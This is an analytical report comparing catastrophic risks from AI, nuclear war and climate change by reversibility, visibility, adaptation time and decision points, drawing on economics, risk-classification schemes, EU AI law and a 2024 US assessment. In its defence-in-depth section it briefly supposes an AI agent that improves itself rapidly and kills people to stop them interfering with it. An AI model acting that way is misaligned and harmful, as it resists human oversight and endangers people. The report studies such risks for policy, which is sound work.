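# Comparing catastrophic risks by reversibility, visibility and decision points: AI, nuclear weapons and climate change

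## The four criteria and why they matter

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of serious harm to human civilization on a global scale. Some of these risks are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, while humans create others, such as nuclear war, climate change and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and governments usually compare catastrophic risks by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. Risks that match on both counts can still differ in whether a known person makes a decision at a known moment, whether people see the harm coming, whether they have minutes or decades to respond, and whether they can repair the damage afterwards.

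Definitions of the most severe risks vary. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed these risks under a mandate from the US Congress in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, call a risk globally catastrophic if it could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide, and existential if it could result in human extinction. The Act, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, also limits "existential" to extinction. Philosophers mostly use a broader definition. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, includes outcomes in which intelligent life survives but its potential is permanently and drastically curtailed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out another problem with using extinction as the test. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out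 early. This report uses the broader definition, in which existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

The wider definition already involves a judgement about reversibility. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it. He adds that either could be terminal for individuals and persecuted groups.

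### Two dams with the same expected loss

Suppose two villages each lie below a dam, and each dam has a 1 in 100 chance of ruining 200 houses over the next twenty years. The expected loss in each village is two houses, so an insurer who looked only at averages would charge both the same premium. But one dam would do its damage by bursting in a storm and flooding the village within minutes, while the other would leak under its wall and soften the houses' foundations over many years.

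A siren, an evacuation route and an engineer with authority to open the spillway at any hour would help the upper village but not the lower one. The lower village needs instruments in the ground, someone whose job is to read them every year, and a settled rule about who pays for repairs that never look urgent. Planners can use probability and damage to estimate roughly how much to spend on each dam, but not what to spend it on. For many of the largest risks, nobody can even state the probability with much confidence.

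### The criteria

A *decision point* is an identifiable moment when an identifiable person or body can bring about or avert the harm. At the upper dam, the decision point is the night of the storm, when the duty engineer either opens the spillway gates or leaves them shut. At the lower dam, an inspector at each of twenty annual inspections notes slightly more seepage than the year before and puts off the repair. No single postponement ruins the village, so the lower dam has no single decision point. Cases like this have given philosophers hard puzzles about tiny harms.

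*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a real decision that was as clearly defined as the engineer's. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the American physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, but wrote in their report that further work on the subject was highly desirable. The test went ahead. Anyone who opposed it had a specific date to act before and a small group of people to persuade.

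*Visibility* is whether those able to act can both observe the harm or its build-up and trace it to its cause while they can still avert it. At the upper dam, a gauge shows the water rising, and nobody doubts where a flood would come from. Below the lower dam, the cellars turn damp early enough to act, but the householders may blame a wet winter or bad drains rather than the dam.

A risk can have a clear decision point and no visibility. Baum gives the example of a radio message that one team of astronomers sent once, in 1974, from the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Nobody knows whether contact with another civilization would benefit humanity or destroy it, and a reply could not arrive for almost 50,000 years.

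*Time for adaptation* is the time from the first usable sign to the point of no return, less the time that people need to decide and to act. (The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avert the harm, whether or not anyone notices it.) As plain bookkeeping:

A = (time of no return − time of first usable sign) − (time to decide + time to act)

The formula was made for this comparison and is not a published measure. Suppose the gauge at the upper dam passes its alarm level at 14:00 and nothing can save the wall from 20:00, which leaves six hours. If the engineer needs one hour to get permission and three hours to draw the reservoir down, A = 6 − 4 = 2 hours. If permission must come from a ministry and takes four hours, A = 6 − 7 = −1 hour, and the village floods despite the warning.

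The leak can end just as badly. Say the first wet patch appears twelve years before the foundations are past saving, the owner, the council and the insurers argue for nine years about the bill, and the repair takes four. Then A = 12 − (9 + 4) = −1 year. A slow harm does not guarantee ample time, because people may also be slow to decide what to do about it. The calculation also separates the remedies: better instruments bring the first usable sign forward, authority delegated in advance shortens the decision, and equipment kept ready shortens the action. Its weakness is that most of the numbers are guesses beforehand, and people often learn when the point of no return was only after it has passed.

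In climate policy, "adaptation" has another meaning, which is adjusting to a changed climate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word this way in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), where he treats adaptation, like emissions cuts, as a response to warming.

*Reversibility* is whether people can restore the earlier state, and how completely, how quickly and at what cost. After a burst, the upper village can rebuild the wall and houses within some years and at great expense, but it cannot bring back the people who died. Below the leaking dam, pumps and a dry season may clear the water from the cellars, but repairing a house that has already buckled costs much more.

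Reversibility has to be judged by degree. Sunstein notes that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* offers a workable way to grade reversibility, by how far the effects would fade if people stopped contributing to them and how far people could reverse them if they tried.

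### The act, the damage and the course of events

"Reversible" can describe an act, the damage it does, or the course of events it starts. Arguments about risk go wrong when a speaker shows that one of these is reversible and a listener concludes that another is.

In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (1983), the economists Anthony Fisher and John Krutilla distinguish between undoing an action and undoing the damage it causes. A legislature that reserves the geysers of Yellowstone National Park for visitors can later repeal the law, and the geysers will still be there to exploit. If an energy company taps the hot water instead, it can later close the plant, but by then the pressure underground may have fallen too far for the geysers to erupt, and no known technique would bring them back. Engineers can likewise dismantle a dam, but by then the reservoir has filled with sediment and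 its soaked banks may have slid into the water, so the river returns to a changed valley.

Fisher and Krutilla also give a case in which the damage keeps growing by itself. When builders in the Arctic strip the plant cover, the bare soil absorbs more heat from the sun, the frozen ground thaws, and gullies form and get worse over the years, even if the builders soon stop stripping.

Undoing an act can itself be dangerous. Baum discusses a proposal to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would cycle out in about five to ten years, so the injection itself is easy to reverse. But if a war or a pandemic stopped the injections abruptly, temperatures would rise quickly towards where they would otherwise have been, perhaps too fast for farmers to know what to plant. An assurance that somebody can always stop an act therefore doesn't establish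 that stopping would be safe.

It also matters whose loss it is. A company that builds too large a factory cannot get its money back, and Fisher and Krutilla accept that this mistake is irreversible for the investor. For the economy as a whole, it is usually negligible. They compare it to the death of one animal in a healthy population, as opposed to the death of the last breeding pair. Catastrophic risks involve losses of the second kind, which also destroy the means of recovery.

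### Why irreversibility matters to someone neutral about risk

Sunstein gives two separate reasons for special concern about irreversible loss. The first is that some goods, such as a species, are different in kind from anything that might replace them. This affects how to think about the loss, but it does not settle how much anyone should pay to prevent it. The second is that knowledge grows, and a person who keeps a choice open can use what is learned later. Economists can quantify this second benefit, which they call option value.

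The number does not depend on caution. Take somebody neutral about risk, who judges every gamble by its average result and would as soon have an even chance of 0 or 4 as a certain 2. An act pays 4 now. Later it turns out either well, worth a further +20, or badly, worth −16, with equal chance. Leaving interest aside, the average results are:

- Act now, with no way back: 4 + ½ × 20 + ½ × (−16) = 6
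- Wait for the news, and act only if it is good: ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10
- Act now, with the freedom to undo the act if the news is bad: 4 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 14

Waiting is the better choice here because it is worth 10, while acting now is worth 6. An ordinary cost-benefit test leads to the wrong choice because it compares acting now only with never acting, which is worth 0. The person who waits gives up the gain of 4 but also avoids the loss of 16. If the act could be undone without loss, acting now would be worth 14 and there would be no reason to wait. The uncertainty is the same in all three cases, and the values differ because of how freely the person can act on new information.

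Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached it in parallel the same year. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates it using the example of clearing a forest for a mine. If the clearing were reversible, any positive benefit today would justify it. Because the clearing is irreversible, today's benefit must also exceed the probability of bad news multiplied by the loss that bad news would bring, discounted for the delay. With the numbers above, that is ½ × 16 = 8, so an act that yields only 4 today falls short. Dasgupta calls this extra requirement the option value of conservation. In its chapter *Quasi-option value*, the OECD measures something slightly different, the gain from waiting over the best choice available to someone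 who must commit now. Here that is 10 − 6 = 4.

The argument for waiting depends on two conditions that are hard to meet for catastrophic risks. Waiting must bring new information, and the information must arrive while the choice is still open. If nothing new is learned, someone who waits and then acts anyway gets ½ × 20 − ½ × 16 = 2, which is worse than the 6 from acting at once. The value of keeping an option open therefore depends on other criteria too, because people need visibility to learn about the risk and time for adaptation to use what they learn.

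The argument can also favour acting early. The OECD chapter notes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities with opposite implications. Money spent on cutting emissions may prove unnecessary and cannot be recovered, but governments also cannot reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. Some economists have concluded that research should come before heavy spending, while Sunstein leans towards early precautions on climate to keep options open. Deciding between these positions by calculation requires estimates of both losses.

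Economists also dispute how general and how large the effect is. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed it for all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise linearly. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Few studies have measured it. The OECD chapter cites work on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also cites a survey of only 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, in which the cost of committing immediately instead of waiting a year was more than 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water. This evidence indicates that option value is real but may not outweigh other considerations.

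### Collingridge's dilemma

People often discover the harms of a new technology by using it on a large scale, so they can't simply wait for the news to arrive, as the person in the worked example does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, built his best-known argument on this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

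Collingridge's example is the car, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these effects, change was hard. Collingridge's explanation is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that businesses and users by then have an interest in keeping things as they are.

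Reversibility is high and visibility low at first, and visibility improves as reversibility falls. A risk's scores therefore change over time. The car's scores in 1908 and 1980 would be almost opposite, so a comparison of risks has to include the date, or at least the stage, it applies to.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct. He meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does only a little damage that they can undo just as quickly and cheaply. This definition combines visibility with reversibility and requires speed in both. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods for making decisions easier to correct, including keeping a range of technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more choices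 open than one that depends on a few very large ones.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that someone ignorant of the future cannot know how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. He thinks Collingridge overstated the ignorance, because most technologies are neither wholly new nor wholly settled. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990, for example, were much more reliable than forecasts about the car in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a matter of degree.

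According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators since 1980 have done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, since a pollutant's chemistry is the same however new the factory. They have also done well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power. Failures in these industries are rare and complicated, which makes the risk hard to study, but competent organizations run a limited number of facilities and can build several layers of protection into each. In such cases, well-placed decision points make up for poor visibility. The harder cases include harms with a newly discovered mechanism, harms that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and technologies so broad and loosely defined that regulators struggle to say what they are regulating.

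Regulation has commonly lagged behind a growing harm and then caught up, as when manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone made them cleaner. According to the same article, this counts as a success only if the environment tolerates the delay without collapsing suddenly or changing irreversibly.

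## Published schemes for classifying catastrophic risks

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of scientists that has advised the German government since 1992, published a scheme for classifying global risks in its 1998 annual report, *World in Transition*. The council rejected letting regulation of these risks catch up only after harm had occurred. It argued that trial and error no longer works when one error could do unacceptable damage worldwide. Because no government can guard against everything, the council wanted a way to decide which risks need which kind of attention. *World in Transition* sorts risks into classes and then assigns policies to each class. Climate scientists, European lawmakers and a group of Oxford researchers have since published their own schemes for other purposes.

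### The German council's eight criteria

Ortwin Renn, a member of the council, and Andreas Klinke, a researcher who worked with it, did most of the work on the classification. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, define its eight criteria as follows:

- *Damage potential*: how much harm the hazard can do.
- *Probability of occurrence*: how likely that harm is.
- *Incertitude*: what the probability estimate leaves open, from statistical error to plain ignorance.
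- *Ubiquity*: how widely the damage spreads geographically.
- *Persistency*: how long the damage lasts.
- *Reversibility*: whether people can restore the state before the damage, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning polluted water.
- *Delay effect*: how much time passes between the triggering event and the damage.
- *Potential of mobilization*: how far the risk offends people's interests and values and so provokes protest, especially when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit.

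The criteria beyond probability and damage draw on research into how the public perceives risk. Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland had already used or proposed similar criteria. Persistency and reversibility are separate because damage that could have been repaired can still last for generations.

The council applied the criteria in two steps. It first sorted risks into three areas. Bundesregierung (2000), the German government's report to parliament with the council's text attached, gives a pair of examples for each. Hydroelectric plants and household landfills are in the normal area, where damage is limited and largely reversible. Multiplying probability by damage is an adequate way to assess these risks, and existing law usually suffices. Large dams and hazardous-waste dumps are in an intermediate area that calls for special care. The third area is for risks so grave that governments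 should normally ban the activity, unless society agrees to accept the danger for the sake of the benefits. Its examples are a collapse of the ocean circulation and nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war when smoke blocks sunlight.

A single extreme value can move a risk out of the normal area. Very high irreversibility is enough if experts have reasonable grounds to suspect a causal link between the trigger and the damage. This condition covers part of what this report means by visibility, the ability to trace a harm to its cause. Risks too poorly understood to meet the condition follow a separate branch of the council's decision tree, which leads to cautious development, stronger resilience, more research and an early-warning system.

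### Six classes from Greek myth

In the second step, the council sorted the remaining risks into six classes. Even with only two values each, high and low, eight criteria allow 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn kept the few that have real examples and an extreme value on at least one criterion. They acknowledge that classifying a risk is expert deliberation in the service of politics, not a scientific task.

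| Class | Probability | Damage | Other defining feature | Examples | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | – | Nuclear power, chemical plants, dams, meteorites | Reduce the possible disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | – | Earthquakes, floods, AIDS, nuclear early-warning systems | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | Runaway greenhouse effect, BSE, some genetic engineering | Take precautions |
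| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency | Persistent organic pollutants, hormone-disrupting chemicals | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change, destabilized ecosystems | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | High mobilization | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust |

The council named one class of risk after Damocles, who dined under a sword that hung by a thread but never fell. For these unlikely but potentially disastrous hazards, it wanted operators first to reduce the damage a disaster could do. The council thought the nuclear industry had concentrated too much on making a meltdown less likely, when redesigning reactors so that a meltdown would do less damage would have helped more. Its second priority was to make systems more resilient to surprises, for instance with back-up equipment, and its third was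 emergency management.

The Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giant, covers risks such as earthquakes and floods, where experts can estimate how much damage an event could do but not how likely it is. The council therefore recommended research and international monitoring first, then strict liability, under which whoever creates a risk pays for the harm even if they were not at fault, and in some cases compulsory insurance.

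The Pythia class, named after the oracle at Delphi whose warnings nobody could interpret, covers risks whose probability and damage are both unknown. Regulators cannot wait for good estimates of these risks, so the council advised them to restrict where people may use a technology and fund more basic research in the meantime. The council put persistent pollutants such as the pesticide DDT in a separate class, Pandora's box, because they remain in the environment for generations. Irreversibility matters most in this class, and the remedy is to replace the substance or, failing that, to confine or ban it.

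The Medusa class covers risks that experts consider small but much of the public does not. Klinke and Renn recommend independent sources of information, a say for affected people in licensing decisions, and further research. The class only makes sense if the experts are right. A regulator could not tell such a risk from a real harm that experts had not yet learned to measure, which is a good reason to continue the research.

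According to the council, Damocles and Cyclops risks tend to occur suddenly, while Pandora, Cassandra and Medusa risks develop gradually during normal operation. Pythia includes accidents and harm that accumulates from continuous emissions. The scheme therefore covers accumulating harm, although the council did not make accumulation a criterion.

### Why climate change is a Cassandra risk

Cassandra correctly foretold the fall of Troy, but the Trojans did not believe her. The Cassandra class covers harm that is probable and large but arrives long after its cause. Klinke and Renn observe that regulators would certainly step in if the delay were shorter. The delay creates a false impression of safety, and people can excuse inaction by saying that somebody will find a remedy in time. Politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to deal with the problem. These risks belong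 in the area that the council would normally prohibit, but they escape a ban because few people feel threatened yet.

The strategy therefore starts by getting governments and companies to take responsibility for the long term. The council proposed codes of conduct for multinational companies, international conventions, and a United Nations panel to assess global risks. Limits on quantities, tradable permits and substitutes would then steadily reduce the risk.

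Klinke and Renn write that Cassandra risks involve hardly any scientific uncertainty. The council, however, rates the reliability of the probability estimate as rather low in its table, as reprinted by the Bundesregierung. If the council is right, doubt about the science helps to explain the inaction, along with short-sightedness, and raising awareness would not fully remedy it.

Of the climate risks, the council placed only gradual climate change under Cassandra. It put a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect and the instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet under Pythia, and a breakdown of the ocean's heat-driven circulation under Cyclops. Greenhouse gas emissions therefore lead to risks in three classes, each with a different first priority. This is reasonable, because the gradual consequences and the abrupt ones (which include what are now called climate tipping points) leave people with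 different amounts of knowledge and time. "Climate change" is thus too broad a label to score as one risk.

The delay effect also differs from time for adaptation, because a long delay gives people time only if they can see the harm coming. Suppose a factory releases a pollutant in year 0, nothing can prevent the damage after year 30, and people fall ill in year 40. If instruments detect the build-up in year 5, people have 25 years to decide and act. If the first sign appears in year 35, they have none, even though the delay is 40 years in both cases.

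### Nuclear war in the council's scheme

The council said little about nuclear war. Nuclear winter is one of its two examples in the prohibited area, which it discussed only briefly. The early-warning systems of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are among the Cyclops examples because human behaviour affects how likely they are to fail. Klinke and Renn cite a study by the Peace Research Institute in Frankfurt that found considerable defects in the Russian early-warning system and the nuclear forces connected to it.

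The standard Cyclops policies fit this example badly. Monitoring the equipment and researching how often it fails would help, but strict liability and compulsory insurance would do little to restrain a government deciding whether to launch its missiles. Few courts or insurers might be left afterwards to award or pay compensation. The scheme also leaves out what an officer or a head of government does after a warning arrives. This gap is understandable because the council was writing about global environmental risks, but it limits how useful the six classes are for comparing nuclear war with other risks.

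A risk can move from one class to another. Klinke and Renn give the example of an imaginary chemical that starts in Pandora's box because it persists and may do irreversible harm. If regulators keep it from spreading everywhere, it becomes a Pythia risk. Once researchers can estimate the damage, it moves to Cyclops. From there it goes to Damocles if its probability turns out to be low, or to Cassandra if the probability is high and the harm delayed. If the probability is high and the harm immediate, they expect the chemical to be banned or quickly replaced. The aim is to bring the risk into the normal area, where ordinary management can cope with it, not to reduce it to zero.

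### The IPCC's criteria for key risks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had a narrower task. Chapter 16 of the impacts and adaptation volume of its Sixth Assessment Report (2022) identifies "key risks", meaning those that could become severe for people or ecosystems. The chapter uses four criteria for severity: the magnitude of the consequences, their likelihood, their timing, and the ability of people or ecosystems to respond.

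Irreversibility counts as part of magnitude rather than as one of the four in its own right. So do the possibility of crossing a threshold and the possibility of setting off further damage elsewhere. Other things being equal, a permanent loss counts as larger than a temporary one. That is a defensible way to treat irreplaceable goods, but it leaves out option value, since a modest loss can still close off a valuable choice.

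The IPCC and the German council seem to disagree about timing. The IPCC considers a risk more severe if it arrives sooner or grows faster, because people and ecosystems then have less time to adjust. The council says climate change is so hard to deal with because its harms come after a long delay. Both can be right, because a later harm leaves more time to adapt only if governments do not take correspondingly longer to decide.

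The ability to respond is close to time for adaptation, but it also covers money, technology and institutions. An early warning is of little use to a coastal town that cannot afford a sea wall. The four criteria do not include visibility. The scheme applies to risks that researchers have already identified, and confidence in the evidence is expressed separately. The criteria also leave out decision points, which is unsurprising because the body behind them assesses research for governments without prescribing what they should do.

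### Reversibility and speed in EU law on AI

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a reversibility test with legal consequences. Annex III lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or assessing who may receive public benefits. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the list if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. To judge this, the Commission must consider eleven factors, including reversibility.

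One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome the AI system helped produce, given the technical means available. The Act adds that outcomes harming health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A company therefore cannot defend a wrongful refusal of benefits by pointing out that an official could reverse it next year, since the applicant may have lost her home by then. But the same three kinds of harm also determine whether a use can join the list, so nearly every serious candidate will fail the reversibility test, and the Commission will learn little from it about which candidates are worse.

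Article 7 also contains something close to a decision point, because the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Other factors include harm the system has already caused and whether people can realistically opt out of its results. These provisions suit decisions about loans, jobs or border crossings, where one official handles one case. The Act covers catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) mainly in its separate rules on "systemic risk".

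The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with those rules. Its safety and security chapter lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. The risk may materialize faster than measures against it can keep up, it may compound or set off other systemic risks, and its effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few actors or events may be able to trigger disproportionately large effects. The risk may also grow with a model's capabilities and with how widely people use it.

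High speed counts towards a systemic risk in the code, whereas slowness aggravates the danger in the council's Cassandra class. A sudden loss of control over an AI system would match several of the code's characteristics. A slow loss of human influence could still match on compounding and difficulty of reversal, but not on speed. In the code, compounding means that one risk amplifies or triggers another. This is narrower than accumulation as used in this report, because thousands of separate small harms could add up to something large without any of them triggering the next. The list does not exclude such a harm, since the characteristics are contributing factors and a risk need not meet all of them. However, an assessor who counted how many characteristics each risk matched would still tend to rate fast risks above slow ones.

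### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) covers only extinction risks and classifies them by how they would get through three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from happening, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* allows some people to survive and rebuild. Each risk gets one label for each layer.

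The labels for prevention depend on how many people it takes to start the harm, and on what those people know and intend. If it takes only a few, the risk is "unseen" when they don't foresee the harm, "accident" when they foresee it but don't intend it, and "malicious" when they intend it. If it takes many, the corresponding labels are "latent", "commons" and "conflict". The paper places the boundary somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people, and notes that most plausible risks fall well to one side of it. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk until scientists discovered the warming. It is now mostly a commons risk, because many people know about the damage but carry on, since each bears only a small part of it.

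Of the schemes here, this one comes closest to separating risks that have a decision point from risks that don't, but the match is imperfect. A small group may cause a disaster without ever facing a clear choice, and a million people may depend on one minister's decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also see a drawback in holding individuals responsible. Blame encourages care, but it also encourages people to hide what they have done, which makes the risk less visible to others.

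The second layer of the scheme concerns how a small event becomes a vast one. Some risks have a *leverage point*, where a single step makes this happen. Nuclear war has one because a few individuals in a chain of command can start it. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step would achieve a great deal. A *cascading* risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps, usually without anybody deciding to spread it, except in escalating conflicts. People then have more chances to respond, provided that they recognize the danger, can cooperate, and have institutions that can act fast enough. Very slow harms can also get past this layer, since people deal badly with problems that will not show for generations.

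Reversibility matters at the third layer. A catastrophe might kill everyone directly, or it might destroy the environment or the social abilities that survivors need to recover. The paper treats a collapsed civilization's chance of recovery as an open and important question.

The same disaster can get different labels depending on how it starts. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm is an accident risk, while one that grows out of a conventional war is a conflict risk, though both spread through leverage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also considered an AI agent that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with it. They classified this as an unseen risk because, in 2020, they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. Under their definitions, it would become an accident risk if the developers recognized the danger and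 went ahead anyway.

The three-layer model covers only extinction and explicitly excludes other ways in which humanity could permanently lose its prospects. This limit matters for AI because a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs would be an existential risk under this report's definition, but would fall outside the model.

### The arithmetic of the three layers

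For a given risk and period, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

If each factor is 0.1, then p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If all three layers slowly weaken until each factor is 0.3, p rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 1 in 37. Tripling each layer's chance of failure therefore makes extinction 27 times as likely. If the change took twenty years at a constant rate, each factor would rise by less than 6 percent a year, from 0.100 to 0.106 in the first year. An official in charge of one layer could easily miss such a change, or notice it and reasonably judge it minor.

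Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe this kind of erosion but don't quantify it. Growing specialization and interdependence between countries can gradually weaken resilience, and regional wars can make it harder for governments to cooperate on any risk. They call such conditions *risk factors* because the conditions weaken defences without themselves threatening extinction. Of the four schemes, this one gives the clearest account of how small changes could add up to a catastrophe.

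In this formula, halving any factor halves p, so planners should look for the factor they can halve most cheaply rather than the largest absolute reduction. If c = 0.8, g = 0.5 and e = 0.01, then p = 0.004. Cutting c from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers p to 0.0035, while cutting e from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers it to 0.002, although the second cut is twenty times smaller in absolute terms. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because little could contain the damage after impact, so the paper would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. It suggests that a large enough budget should usually be spread across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one of them run out.

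The product is correct however closely the layers are linked, because g and e are defined as conditional probabilities, and each already takes account of the failures before it. Anyone who instead estimates how often each layer fails on its own and multiplies those figures is assuming that the layers fail independently.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose world politics breaks down in one period out of ten, and each layer then fails with probability 0.7. In the other nine periods, each layer fails with probability 1/30. Each layer fails one time in ten on average, so an analyst who multiplied the averages would get 0.001. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × (1/30)³, or about 0.034, which is 34 times higher. The correct conditional values are c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e ≈ 0.69. Once prevention has failed, the world is probably in a bad period, so the other two layers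 are likely to fail as well.

Real disasters can have common causes of this sort. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the airport where they collided, and the congestion prevented the planes from using the separate taxiing and take-off routes that would normally have kept them apart. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also slow research on a treatment. Anyone who uses the formula has to build such effects into g and e by judgement, with little data to go on for events without precedent.

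### Where decisions come in

The table compares the schemes on the four criteria, with the two EU texts in separate rows.

| Scheme | Reversibility | Time | Visibility | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German council | Separate criterion | Delay between trigger and damage | Partly, through incertitude and the suspected causal link | No criterion |
| IPCC key risks | Part of magnitude | Timing and ability to respond | No criterion | No criterion |
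| AI Act, Article 7 | Separate factor | No criterion | Partly, through harm already caused | Whether a person can override the system |
| Code of Practice | Separate characteristic | Speed | No criterion | Whether a few actors or events can trigger the harm |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Recovery after a global catastrophe | Speed, and chances to respond | Whether people foresee and recognize the harm | Number of people involved, and leverage points |

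Every scheme in the table includes reversibility and counts irreversible harms as worse. All but one include some measure of time, though they differ on whether fast or slow harms deserve more concern. Only three include anything related to decision points, and none requires an assessor to identify who could avert the harm and when.

One likely reason is that these schemes classify hazards, while decision points depend at least as much on institutions. The physics of a nuclear warhead is the same whether one person or five must agree to launch it. The council did address responsible parties in its remedies, where it wanted policy to start as close as possible to whoever creates a risk and relied heavily on liability to achieve this. Liability works best when a court can identify the party that caused the damage, so it works well for a chemical plant and poorly for a gas that billions of people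 emit. The eight criteria do not distinguish these two cases.

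## The 2024 United States assessment of six catastrophic risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next thirty years. Their agencies sought help from RAND, a research organization that runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, covers AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

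Willis and colleagues wrote the assessment by reviewing existing unclassified research. For each risk they asked what natural and human processes could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, whether the risk would change over the next decade, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was.

### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues thought a death toll alone was too narrow a test of catastrophe, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still damage governments and social structures so badly that civil society stopped working. They therefore sorted consequences into four categories.

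| Category | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Damage to nature and to the services people get from it | From minor degradation, through a shift to a different equilibrium, to destruction |
| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Economic losses and failures of governance of varying degrees |
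| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, of ties with other people, or of control over one's surroundings | From minor loss to complete loss of all capabilities |

The assessment also grades geographic extent (regional or smaller, continental, hemispheric or global) and duration (months or years, decades, centuries or longer) for every category except mortality.

The fourth category comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that make up human well-being. Willis and colleagues define it loosely, because a precise measure would require agreement about what it means to be human. It matters most for AI. If machines made every important decision while everybody lived comfortably, people would have lost control over their surroundings even though nobody had died. Such a future can count as a catastrophe under the fourth category, although that category's scale is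 one of the least exact.

Slow harms fit the scales less well. Duration measures how long a harm lasts, not how long it takes to build up, so Willis and colleagues discuss timing separately for each risk. The mortality scale counts only deaths within a few years. Willis and colleagues cite a projection that climate change will cause 529,000 deaths a year by 2050. Three years at that rate would total about 1.6 million deaths, which is in the lowest band. Thirty years would total about 16 million, enough for the next band up, but the scale doesn't count deaths over so long a period.

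### Recovery or no recovery

Willis and colleagues distinguish four direct outcomes of a hazard: an effect short of catastrophe, a catastrophe, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. After each, humanity either recovers or never does. They define collapse as a relatively rapid breakdown of society and politics, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government.

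The assessment also grades how well researchers understand each step. It assigns high confidence to the claims that humanity can recover from lesser disasters and that extinction is permanent. Confidence is medium for recovery from a catastrophe, since history offers some examples, and low for recovery from a collapse. In the assessment, low confidence means that new research could easily change the current view, not that the probability is low.

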